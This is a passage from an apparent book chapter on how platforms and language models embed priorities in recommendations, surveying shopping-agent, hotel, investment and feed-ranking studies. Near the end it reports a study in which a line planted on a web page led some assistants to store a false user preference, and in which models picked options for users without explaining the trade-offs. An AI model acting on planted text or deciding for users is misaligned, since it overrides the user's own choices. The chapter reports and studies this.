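Online marketplaces have used different criteria to decide which products and offers to favour. Zhang (2026) notes in *The Limits of Recommender Systems* that eBay redesigned its product pages in 2011 to highlight the cheapest offer from a top-rated seller. Amazon says its search takes account of price, delivery speed and return rates. The Chinese marketplace Pinduoduo reportedly gave products extra weight during a 2024 sale if their sellers cut prices.

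Sellers respond to a platform's ranking rules, which makes the rules' effects harder to foresee. In Zhang's theoretical model, the platform fixes its weights on quality and price before sellers set their prices. The sellers' total profit is highest under a rule that rewards only quality, while buyers gain most at an extreme where sellers earn no profit.

### Sixteen possible aims

*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists sixteen objectives that can guide a platform's recommendations. One of them, independent advice, serves as the benchmark, and each of the other fifteen can give a platform a reason to depart from it.

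| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice |
| Value now | Earning from other firms' sales; earning from the platform's own offers; extracting more from users; sponsored recommendation; creating advertising space; learning users' preferences |
| Value later | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; dependence on the platform's other services; preserving the platform's position as gateway |
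| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of others; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; integrity and safety |

A ranking that departs from independent advice isn't always bad for users, since the listed objectives include public welfare and safety. Most of the objectives are commercial, though, and several are easy to recognise.

The airlines that put their own flights at the top of travel agents' screens were doing what competition lawyers now call self-preferencing. The EU fined Google €890 million for self-preferencing in search, according to *Explaining self-preferencing* (Rijo, 2026).

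Sellers pay for a better position in sponsored recommendations. Franck and Peitz point out that a platform can raise the value of these paid places by making its unpaid results worse, because a seller whom shoppers can't otherwise find has more reason to buy a place.

Retention means keeping people on the platform or bringing them back. Most feeds that rank by predicted likes and replies serve this aim. A platform may accept less profit from today's visit to encourage later visits.

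In operational steering, a platform ranks options to send demand where there is spare capacity. A food delivery app, for example, might put a restaurant first because several couriers are waiting nearby. A platform that wants to protect its position as an intermediary may instead rank sellers lower if they offer better terms elsewhere, such as a hotel with cheaper rooms on its own website.

### Why the order doesn't reveal the aim

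The delivery app's customers may be glad to see that restaurant first, because their food will arrive sooner. But the company could produce the same list whether it aimed to use idle couriers, give good advice or keep customers loyal, so the list alone doesn't show its aim. Franck and Peitz call this the inferential gap between a design and its objective. They add that a practice such as self-preferencing can serve different purposes, and that a platform can produce similar effects without favouring its own offers.

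Outsiders can misjudge why a video subscription platform recommends a programme. *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) models a platform that offers its own programmes alongside other companies'. It pays those companies a fixed fee, so it saves nothing today by sending viewers to its own programmes. It may still favour them to strengthen its position in the next round of negotiations. But it also wants users to expect good viewing, which gives it a reason to recommend whichever programmes looked better at the outset, including another company's. An outsider who saw one of the platform's own series at the top couldn't tell which of these reasons explained its position.

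Franck and Peitz judge a ranking by asking four questions: how visible each offer is and how that affects choices, what the ranking would otherwise have looked like, what explains the difference, and whether it causes the suspected harm. The second question is hard because an investigator can either hold prices and the range of sellers fixed or allow for how sellers would respond to a different rule. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a ranking helps or harms people.

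Published weights show what a platform's ranking rewards, but not why. X's 20 points for a copied link may reflect a belief that people pass on what they value, or a wish to attract visitors from other sites. The formula is the same either way, as with the shirt company's software in the first chapter. A reader of the code can still work out that a copied link counts as much as 28 likes, and that may matter more than the motive to someone deciding whether to trust the feed.

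### Ranking by what users say they want

Researchers can also change the objective and measure the effect. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

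The table compares the engagement ranking with the chronological one, measuring differences in standard deviations (SD) of each outcome in the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
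| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

Users slightly preferred Twitter's engagement ranking to a chronological feed overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter had found in internal experiments that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they wanted the political content.

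The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers saw fewer tweets from political opponents. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without this side effect.

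The study gives good evidence about what Twitter's ranking selected that month, but weaker evidence about how a feed based on stated preferences would work over a year. The pool was only twenty tweets, half of them from the engagement ranking, while a platform could choose from far more, including civil posts by political opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged the tweets at a single point in time.

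### Five other feeds for six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment that changed what people saw. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension altered Facebook, Reddit and X on participants' computers between September 2024 and February 2025, around the American presidential election. The first alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the second also moved down insults and outrage. The third replaced political posts with posts that broke party stereotypes, and the fourth replaced them with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

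The researchers had planned to combine the five groups and look at ten main outcomes, of which three changed significantly:

- **Hostility between parties** fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.
- **Time spent** fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.
- **Users' reported experience** got worse by 0.038 SD.

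American partisan hostility has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so a 1.5-point drop reverses about two and a half years of growth. The effect is still tiny compared with the differences between individuals. With ten outcomes tested, a result at the 5 per cent significance level could also be due to chance. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users, offers some support for the result. People who saw fewer hostile and antidemocratic posts felt more warmly about the other party, and the reranking had no significant effect on reposts or likes.

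Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no effect on polarisation, but they tested other changes, such as a chronological feed. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives this as the most likely reason for the different results. Its team expects a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, partly because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. Adoption by a platform would also change what people post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people gradually learn from the ranking what to post, which an experiment on individual readers can't measure.

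Four of the five alternatives appeared to increase time spent on X, so its existing ranking was probably not the best possible even at holding attention. This suggests that a platform doesn't always have to give up business to do good, though the usual trade-off between the two did appear on Facebook. Users' experience also declined, most of all with the added news and the posts that broke stereotypes. Added news was one of the two alternatives that significantly reduced hostility on their own, so anyone choosing that feed would have to decide how much worse an experience to accept for a little less hostility.

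### The platforms' case and a feed with sliders

Platforms can fairly reply that they have to put something first. Franck and Peitz agree that an unfiltered list is generally not a useful benchmark, because selecting and ordering are part of the service. A chronological feed also favours some users, namely those who post most often.

Engagement is also some evidence of what people want. Milli's participants rated the engagement feed slightly higher overall, and Stray's participants reported slightly worse experiences when researchers replaced their usual feeds. Platforms also get far more clicks than survey responses. But Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, observes that someone may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear or to check whether it is true, and platforms can't reliably tell which from watch time alone. In October 2026 Facebook began to let users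 describe their interests in their own words. It combines these descriptions with its existing signals, so users still don't know how much their words count.

MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, makes that weighting visible. Jonathan Stray built it with the researcher Renée DiResta. DiResta and Kramer (2026) report in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that it had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026. Users first decide where posts come from. In one example, 30 per cent come from accounts the user follows, 20 per cent from posts those accounts liked, 25 per cent from favourite authors and topics, and 25 per cent from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others, so the user has to weigh one source against another. Separate sliders set the weights on engagement and on how constructive a post is, and other settings limit repeated authors and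 topics.

MySky's makers say they haven't found the correct values for a feed, and that "there is no value-free algorithm". Their sliders let users set how much weight engaging posts get relative to constructive ones. Someone still had to define "constructive" and choose where the sliders start, and users who never open the panel get those choices by default.

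## Whose priorities does a language model apply when nobody has stated any?

A buyer who asks a language model to find "a good supplier" sees no weights. X could publish the value of a like because somebody had typed it into the feed's code. A language model contains billions of learned numbers, but none of them is labelled as the value of a week or a star. It still picks one supplier over another, and a long series of such choices shows how much of one thing it gives up for another. Researchers have measured this for shopping, hotel rooms and investments, using a method that economists developed for people. (A later chapter compares other ways to infer priorities from behaviour.)

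### Working out weights from choices

The method is called a discrete-choice model. It assumes that each option has a score and that the chooser picks the highest. One part of the score depends on features the researcher can measure, and the rest is random. For a lamp j with price p and star rating r, the measurable part might be

Vⱼ = βₚ ln pⱼ + βᵣrⱼ

where βₚ and βᵣ are the unknown weights. Under a standard assumption about the random part, the probability of choosing lamp j from n lamps is

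Pⱼ = exp(Vⱼ) / (exp(V₁) + … + exp(Vₙ))

The economist Daniel McFadden developed this version, the conditional logit, in the 1970s. The researcher records many choices, and a computer finds the weights that make those choices most probable.

The weights then give an exchange rate. Suppose the rating rises by Δr and the price is λ times as high as before. The score stays the same when βₚ ln λ + βᵣΔr = 0, so

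λ = exp(−βᵣΔr / βₚ)

This uses the same ratio of weights as the exchange rate in the first chapter, but the logarithm makes it a percentage of the price instead of an amount in euros. Doubling both weights makes the choices more predictable and leaves λ unchanged. The fitted weights summarise what a model chose, but they don't show that it calculates a weighted sum internally.

### Eight products on a page

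In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop. Each page showed eight Amazon products of one type, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The prompt gave no requirements and asked the model to buy whatever would suit "a typical person". The researchers shuffled the positions, randomly changed prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly attached badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Randomising these features let them isolate each one's effect on the models' choices. Each of three models made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices.

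For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimated weights were 4.913 on the rating and −1.623 on the logarithm of the price. An extra 0.1 star therefore offset a price rise of 35 per cent, since λ = exp(0.4913/1.623) = 1.354. The table shows the price rise that each improvement offset.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 star higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
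| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |

Suppose an AI shopping assistant has to choose between two otherwise identical lamps, one with 4.4 stars for $20 and one with 4.5 stars for $30. According to the fitted weights, GPT-4.1 would choose the more expensive lamp 54 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 46 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 41 per cent. A shopper who switched assistants would therefore get a different trade-off between price and quality, probably without knowing it.

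The percentages depend partly on the researchers' formula. It uses the logarithm of price, so Claude's 35 per cent means $7 on a $20 lamp and $177 on a $500 washing machine. The study doesn't report whether a formula in plain dollars would fit better. The figures for the top row are also less certain than those for ratings, because about two thirds of the random price changes were smaller than a factor of 1.35, and doubling the price is at the edge of what the researchers tested.

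Few shoppers would knowingly pay nearly double for a product because it is in the top row. The order here was random, so position was not the useful clue it can be in a shop that lists its best offers first. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right-hand side. Among eight identical products, Claude would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 per cent of the time, and about five times as often if that product were moved to the middle of the top row. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list.

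During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Allouah and colleagues repeated some of the tests with the same products and prompt, and found that the bestselling office lamp and toilet paper had both changed. One Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. A slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row.

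Prompts changed some of these priorities much more than others. An instruction to ignore position lowered the weight on the top row only from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude and from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1. The researchers then added the sentence "The user is price sensitive." In the September 2025 tests, an extra 0.1 star in the rating had offset a price rise of 32 per cent for Claude, 64 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 34 per cent for Gemini. With the longer prompt, these figures, calculated from the published weights, fell to 4, 5 and 2 per cent. The "Overall Pick" badge lost almost all its value for Claude and GPT-4.1.

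A user can therefore change a model's priorities with five words, without specifying how price sensitive they are. Someone who would pay 10 per cent more for a slightly better lamp might still call themselves price sensitive, and would then get the cheaper lamp.

These are 2025 models, and their makers have since released several newer generations, so the exchange rates are best read as evidence that such rates exist and differ. Studies from 2026 cover some newer models but measure other preferences.

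### A hotel room for somebody else

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel on a user's behalf, using 240 pairs of rooms that cost HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. Price entered their formula directly, so dividing the weight on a feature by the size of the weight on price gives the feature's value in Hong Kong dollars. The last column shows what people in a 2015 study were willing to pay for the same features.

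| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Alcohol in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Free smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than people did and free cancellation far more. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because an assistant that knows nothing about the user's plans has a reason to keep the booking flexible. The researchers also treat the human figures as a reference rather than the right answer.

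The value of the hotel club is harder to defend, because its description was longer than the others and mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. When the researchers cut those details, the club's value for Llama fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A hotel could therefore raise the value of a feature by writing a longer description of it.

Information about the user changed the values sharply. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the value of the club rose by a factor of 6 to 10. Another prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. Gemini's choices then implied a value of HK$92,562 for the club, nearly 30 times the price of the most expensive room, which means that price had almost stopped affecting the choice. For a student travelling on a budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room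 every time, and the other two models did so in more than 95 per cent of cases. Reusens and colleagues point out that real budget travellers may be less strict and pay a little more for comfort when the difference is small.

The researchers also tried four smaller models but left them out of the main results. Some of these kept choosing the first room whatever it offered, or appeared to favour higher-priced rooms. Such models still make recommendations, but they have no meaningful exchange rate between comfort and money.

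### How much risk to take

A company that asks a model to compare investments or suppliers may also leave open how much risk to accept. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on pairs of investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected yearly return μ and a standard deviation σ, which served as the measure of risk. The model had to answer with a single letter. The researchers fitted the score

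V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a positive β means that the model avoids risk. For models whose internal numbers are public, they could read the scores for "A" and "B" directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers.

All twelve models avoided risk, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. To score as well as a portfolio with an expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, a portfolio with a standard deviation of 30 per cent would need an expected return of about 9.6 per cent with Qwen and 15.8 per cent with Ministral. A company could therefore get opposite advice on the same investment from these two models, even if both forecast its returns perfectly.

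These preferences were stable in some ways. No model preferred a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk, and the models rarely preferred one portfolio to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But several put nearly all the probability on one letter when A and B were the same portfolio. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it can decide between two options that are almost equally good.

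Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both original portfolios also changed the odds between them. Gemma 4 31B's average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. This resembles the rank reversals in tenders, but here the order usually stayed the same and only the strength of the preference changed. Buchanan and Foster note that the instability becomes visible only when two options are close. A default attitude to risk also matters most in those choices.

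They then showed that an organisation can set this attitude through fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which originally had a β of 0.009, towards targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new portfolios, the resulting β values were 0.000087 and 0.004560. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but they fall outside the intervals calculated from its standard errors. The differences are too small to matter to an investor. Fine-tuning also made the model treat identical portfolios almost equally.

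The study covers only answers from models that don't reason step by step first. The models were also asked which portfolio they preferred for "your annual financial portfolio", with no mention of a client. A model that reasons at length about a particular client's money might behave differently.

### Familiar names and websites

Brands and sellers can also affect a model's recommendations, even when the user hasn't mentioned them. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. In each list, one product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

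That advantage was easy to overcome. When an invented brand had the smallest advantage the researchers tested in price, rating, reviews or ingredients, it won 64 to 80 per cent of the time on average. They estimate that a rating 0.075 stars higher was enough to win half the recommendations. But the models differed greatly. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 22 per cent with Claude Sonnet.

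For two of the three models, the brand worked much like a tie-breaker. A shopper loses little from that if the products are the same, and a known brand may be a reasonable sign of quality. But a new company loses every sale until it can show that its product is different, which gives it an incentive to make up a difference. Chu and Hou found that when the products were identical, authority claims such as invented clinical evidence let an unknown brand beat the known one in 73 per cent of trials.

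In real searches, the website that sells a product can affect a model's choice more than what the user asked for. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated the order so that every result appeared in every position. All twelve models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

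The researchers also paired results so that one met an extra requirement, and counted the cases where a model selected only one of the two. When the worse result came from a favoured website and the better one from a disfavoured website, the typical model chose the worse one 68 per cent of the time. When the better result came from the favoured website, it chose the worse one 2 per cent of the time. When both websites were neutral, it did so 19 per cent of the time.

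Some of this could reflect real differences between the offers, so Song and colleagues swapped the website names and kept the titles and descriptions the same. In shopping, having the favoured name raised an offer's chance of being selected by 27 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 39 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 65 for Llama 4 Maverick. The effect was usually smaller for hotels and papers.

A model's preference for a website may partly reflect a prediction about price. When a listing didn't show a price, models sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by saying it was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points, but most of it remained. Telling the models that the website had no relation to the price made almost no difference. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap lowered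 the preference by 7 to 23 points, but a user would have to know which shop the model disfavoured.

Models can also make assumptions about where the user lives. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Sweden put 2,070 questions in English to three models in March 2025. The questions came from imagined users with different priorities, such as saving money or protecting the environment. Tesla appeared among the first five recommendations in about 90 per cent of answers about electric cars. Gemini 1.5 Flash's ten most frequent suggestions for a weekend away were all American cities, and GPT-4o's were nine American cities and Barcelona. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 leaned towards European cities but still favoured American universities.

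Rienecker and colleagues compare the weekend suggestions with the cities that attract the most international visitors, most of which are in Asia. This comparison is weak because people rarely cross an ocean for a weekend. The models may have treated anyone writing in English as living in the United States. That is still a poor default for a Swedish user, who cannot tell from a list of American towns that the model made any assumption. The three models are now old, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today.

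### How training can set a default

Song and colleagues also deliberately created a preference in three small models. They invented pairs of shop names and trained the models to choose the product that better met a request. In one version of the training data, the better product came from the first shop 80 per cent of the time. The models then chose that shop in 70 to 75 per cent of new cases where both products were equally good. When each shop had the better product half the time, no preference appeared. The models learned to favour a shop without being told to, because training rewarded them for choosing the better product and the shop's name helped predict which one that was.

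Another route runs through the people who judge a model's answers. Developers often show human raters pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which one they prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. The usual reward model gives each answer a a single score R and applies the discrete-choice formula to two options:

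P(a preferred to b) = exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)))

Raters may disagree because they have different priorities, but each answer gets one score, so some rule must combine their views. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average share of wins against the other answers.

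In an invented example, 100 raters compare three answers to a question about suppliers. Sixty care most about cost and rank the cheap supplier first, the reliable one second and the luxury one third. The other forty rank the reliable supplier first, the luxury one second and the cheap one third.

| Recommended supplier | Against cheap | Against reliable | Against luxury | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
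| Cheap | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reliable | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Luxury | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model scores the reliable supplier highest, although 60 per cent of raters prefer the cheap one. If the developers had left the luxury supplier out of the comparisons, the cheap one would have won by 60 to 40. This is another rank reversal, and it depends on which answers the raters happened to see.

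One argument for the Borda count is that it tends to reward compromises. In this example, the reliable supplier is nobody's last choice. But a developer who wanted the majority to decide, or wanted to take account of how strongly people felt, would need a different rule. A developer who runs the standard training gets the Borda count by default. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer, which would at least show where raters disagree.

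*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) later identified a further problem in reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of their features. It proved that standard training can produce a model that ranks one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. These results show how training can set priorities without anyone choosing them, but they don't explain why GPT-4.1 valued a tenth of a star so highly. Explaining that would require access to its training data.

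### Deciding for the user

A model can avoid imposing a priority by explaining the trade-off and letting the user choose. Whether it does so can depend on an unrelated user preference. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 20 choices that depend on the user's own values, such as which type of life insurance to buy. Some models had a stored note that the user "prefers short, simple answers". Two other AI models judged whether each answer picked an option without explaining the trade-off.

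| Model | Decided for the user with the note |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% |

Without the note, the rate was 0 to 3 per cent. In one case, Gemini told a parent of two young children to take the train to Edinburgh instead of flying, because the train was better for their carbon footprint and usually easier. The user had earlier asked for brevity, and Gemini's answer also included a ranking of priorities. With only 40 answers per model, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

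Cahyono also tested a stronger case, in which a visible line on a web page told AI assistants that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. DeepSeek and Gemini saved this as the user's preference and then decided for the user in 95 and 80 per cent of answers respectively, while Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna never did.

One remedy that worked fairly well was to have the model list the essential points without seeing the notes about the user's preferences, and then write a simple answer. In a test where the notes described an anxious user who liked brevity, and the user also asked for simplicity, the share of answers that decided for the user fell from 60 to 15 per cent for DeepSeek and from 40 per cent to zero for Claude Haiku.

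### Answers that depend on stated criteria

Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, argues that some questions have no single correct answer until somebody supplies a criterion. For example, suppose a model must choose between two students for a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, while student B has 8.7 and severe need. To pick one, the model has to apply its own weighting of grades against need. Venugopal recommends that it answer conditionally, choosing A if the scholarship rewards merit and B if it rewards need, and ask for a weight if both count.

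The argument is sound but close to true by definition, because Venugopal counts an answer as fully correct only if it follows from the facts in the question. The useful question is how well the remedy would work, and the paper contains no experiments to test this.

For the three firms in the first chapter, a model could name the best firm for each range of values the buyer might place on saving a week. This takes one sentence and leaves the valuation to the buyer.

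The scholarship is harder, because the weights on grades and need don't determine the winner by themselves. Suppose the model divides grades by 10, which gives 0.95 and 0.87, and scores moderate need as 0.5 and severe need as 1. Student A then wins only if grades carry more than 86 per cent of the weight. If the model instead gives the stronger candidate on each criterion 1 and the other 0, student A wins whenever grades carry more than 50 per cent. A committee that put 70 per cent of the weight on grades would therefore get student B under the first formula and student A under the second, just as the scoring formula can change the winner of a tender. The conditional answer has to state the formula too, or put the trade-off in terms the committee can judge, such as how many grade points it would give up to help a student in severe need.

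With six or seven criteria, a full list of conditions would be too long to read. The model could mention only those that would change which option ranks first, but it would have to identify them correctly. Users in a hurry may also prefer a recommendation with its main assumption stated, which Venugopal allows when someone needs a decision.

A more serious difficulty is that a model's stated criteria may leave out something that affects its choice. In the shopping experiment, the standard prompt already told each model to explain its main criteria and its assumptions about the user before buying. Being in the top row still raised a product's chance of being chosen as much as a large price cut did. A conditional answer can show the buyer which trade-offs the model has listed, but it can't rule out the influence of a product's position or a shop's name.

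An agent that places orders by itself also cannot leave the choice open each time. Its owner has to set the exchange rate between money and time beforehand, for example €2,500 for each week saved. If the owner says only "Price matters to us", the agent has to fill in the number.

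## Why do these recommendations look neutral, and could they be?

A developer could accept that targets, weights, thresholds and training all reflect priorities and still hope to build a neutral system that reports the facts and leaves the user to set every priority. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s whether even scientists can do this, and their arguments apply quite directly to software that makes predictions.

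### The cost of being wrong

The best-known argument that a scientist can't avoid value judgements comes from the philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner wanted to show that values belong to the scientific method itself. Defenders of value-free science already accepted that values influence which problems scientists study, and that scientists have personal biases. But they held that the choice of problem comes before the science starts, and that a good scientist tries to keep the biases out.

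Scientists accept or reject hypotheses that no amount of evidence can prove completely. To accept one, a scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, someone who declares a drug free of a lethal dose of poison should be surer than someone who declares a batch of belt buckles free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked how sure they needed to be. The threshold formula in an earlier chapter expresses the same idea in numbers.

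In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves values, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys. The doctor needs more certainty than the vet, so no single verdict suits both. A verdict strict enough for children would make the vet throw away usable vaccine. Jeffrey proposed that the laboratory give both the same probability that the vaccine is safe and let each decide whether to use it.

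As an invented example, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the lot contains live virus. Discarding a good lot does 1 unit of harm, and using a contaminated lot does 10,000 units with children and 100 with monkeys. The doctor should then reject any lot with a risk above about 1 in 10,000, and the vet any lot with a risk above about 1 in 100. The doctor rejects this lot and the vet uses it, and the laboratory hasn't had to compare harm to children with harm to monkeys.

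Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his proposal. He also admitted that ordinary science looks quite different, since physics books state Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities.

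Rudner's objection applies to software vendors. Before selling a model that reports probabilities, a vendor has to decide how much testing is enough, and medical software should presumably get more than film recommendations. Under Jeffrey's proposal, the vendor still has to make that decision but avoids a larger one, because it no longer has to guess how bad an error would be for each customer.

### When the software reports only a score

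Jeffrey's proposal seems to suit software well, since a program can attach a probability to every case. Suppose two companies use the same model, and it gives an invoice a 15 per cent chance of being faulty. With the costs in the earlier chapter, a company that ignored its suppliers' losses would check the invoice, while one that counted them would pay it.

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson considers this defence in the case of COMPAS, a program that judges across the United States use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The developer's guide describes five steps in managing a case. The program's score is part of the first, and court staff carry out the other four, which include interpretation and planning. A judge might use the same score to refuse bail or to decide who should get help to stay out of trouble. On this view, the risk of a wrong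 decision lies with the judge, not the program.

Johnson doubts that developers can treat such scores as mere information, because research indicates that they sway judges, often in ways that widen sentencing disparities for people from marginalised groups. A program that only updated probabilities might have some claim to be value-free, but Johnson argues that few programs in use would qualify, since most machine learning programs also classify, filter or rank.

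The way a report presents results can also introduce value judgements. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion partly by generalising the assumption about the form in which scientists have to communicate their results to policy makers. For example, a software dashboard might show risks as green, amber or red. Even if the model calculates an exact probability, somebody has decided where amber begins, and a user who sees only the colour can't apply a different standard.

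Jeffrey's proposal fits a supplier ranking even less well. A score of 82.5 is a total that already trades off delivery time against price, not a probability, and a buyer who doesn't know the formula can't undo that trade-off. To follow Jeffrey, the software would have to show the price and the probability of each delivery date separately. Even then, a probability helps only if it concerns the right outcome, and the hospital software forecast the wrong one, cost.

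### Values inside the model

Johnson argues that values would still enter a model that reported only probabilities. Any set of data fits many possible generalisations, so the people who build a model need other reasons to choose one. Defenders of value-free science allow reasons that are supposed to lead to the truth, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with existing theories, and exclude social and moral ones. Johnson uses arguments from the philosopher Helen Longino to question whether anyone can separate the two kinds.

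Neutrality is difficult partly because reasonable standards for a model conflict. A simple model is easier to work with, but a more flexible one may better represent people who differ from the majority. To justify either choice, the developer usually has to say what the model is for and whom it will affect.

Simplicity can also favour some people over others. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials hadn't accounted for average differences in how men and women metabolise the drug. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity in a society that treated men as the standard case.

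A defender of value-free science would be partly right to reply that the dose was simply wrong for women, and that more accurate research would have corrected it without any moral argument. But accuracy costs money, and somebody has to decide for which groups to pay for it. Johnson makes a similar point about software that recognises human shapes: 70 per cent accuracy would be enough for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy.

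In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than seven thousand COMPAS scores and found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate it did White defendants. Computer scientists then proved that, in general, no score can be equally accurate for both groups and also produce equal shares of false alarms and misses. Amsterdam faced much the same conflict when it scored welfare applicants. People who want to equalise false alarms argue that a wrong label does particular harm to Black defendants, while defenders of the program argue that unaided judges would be more biased. Both sides are arguing about how serious the errors are, as Rudner would have expected.

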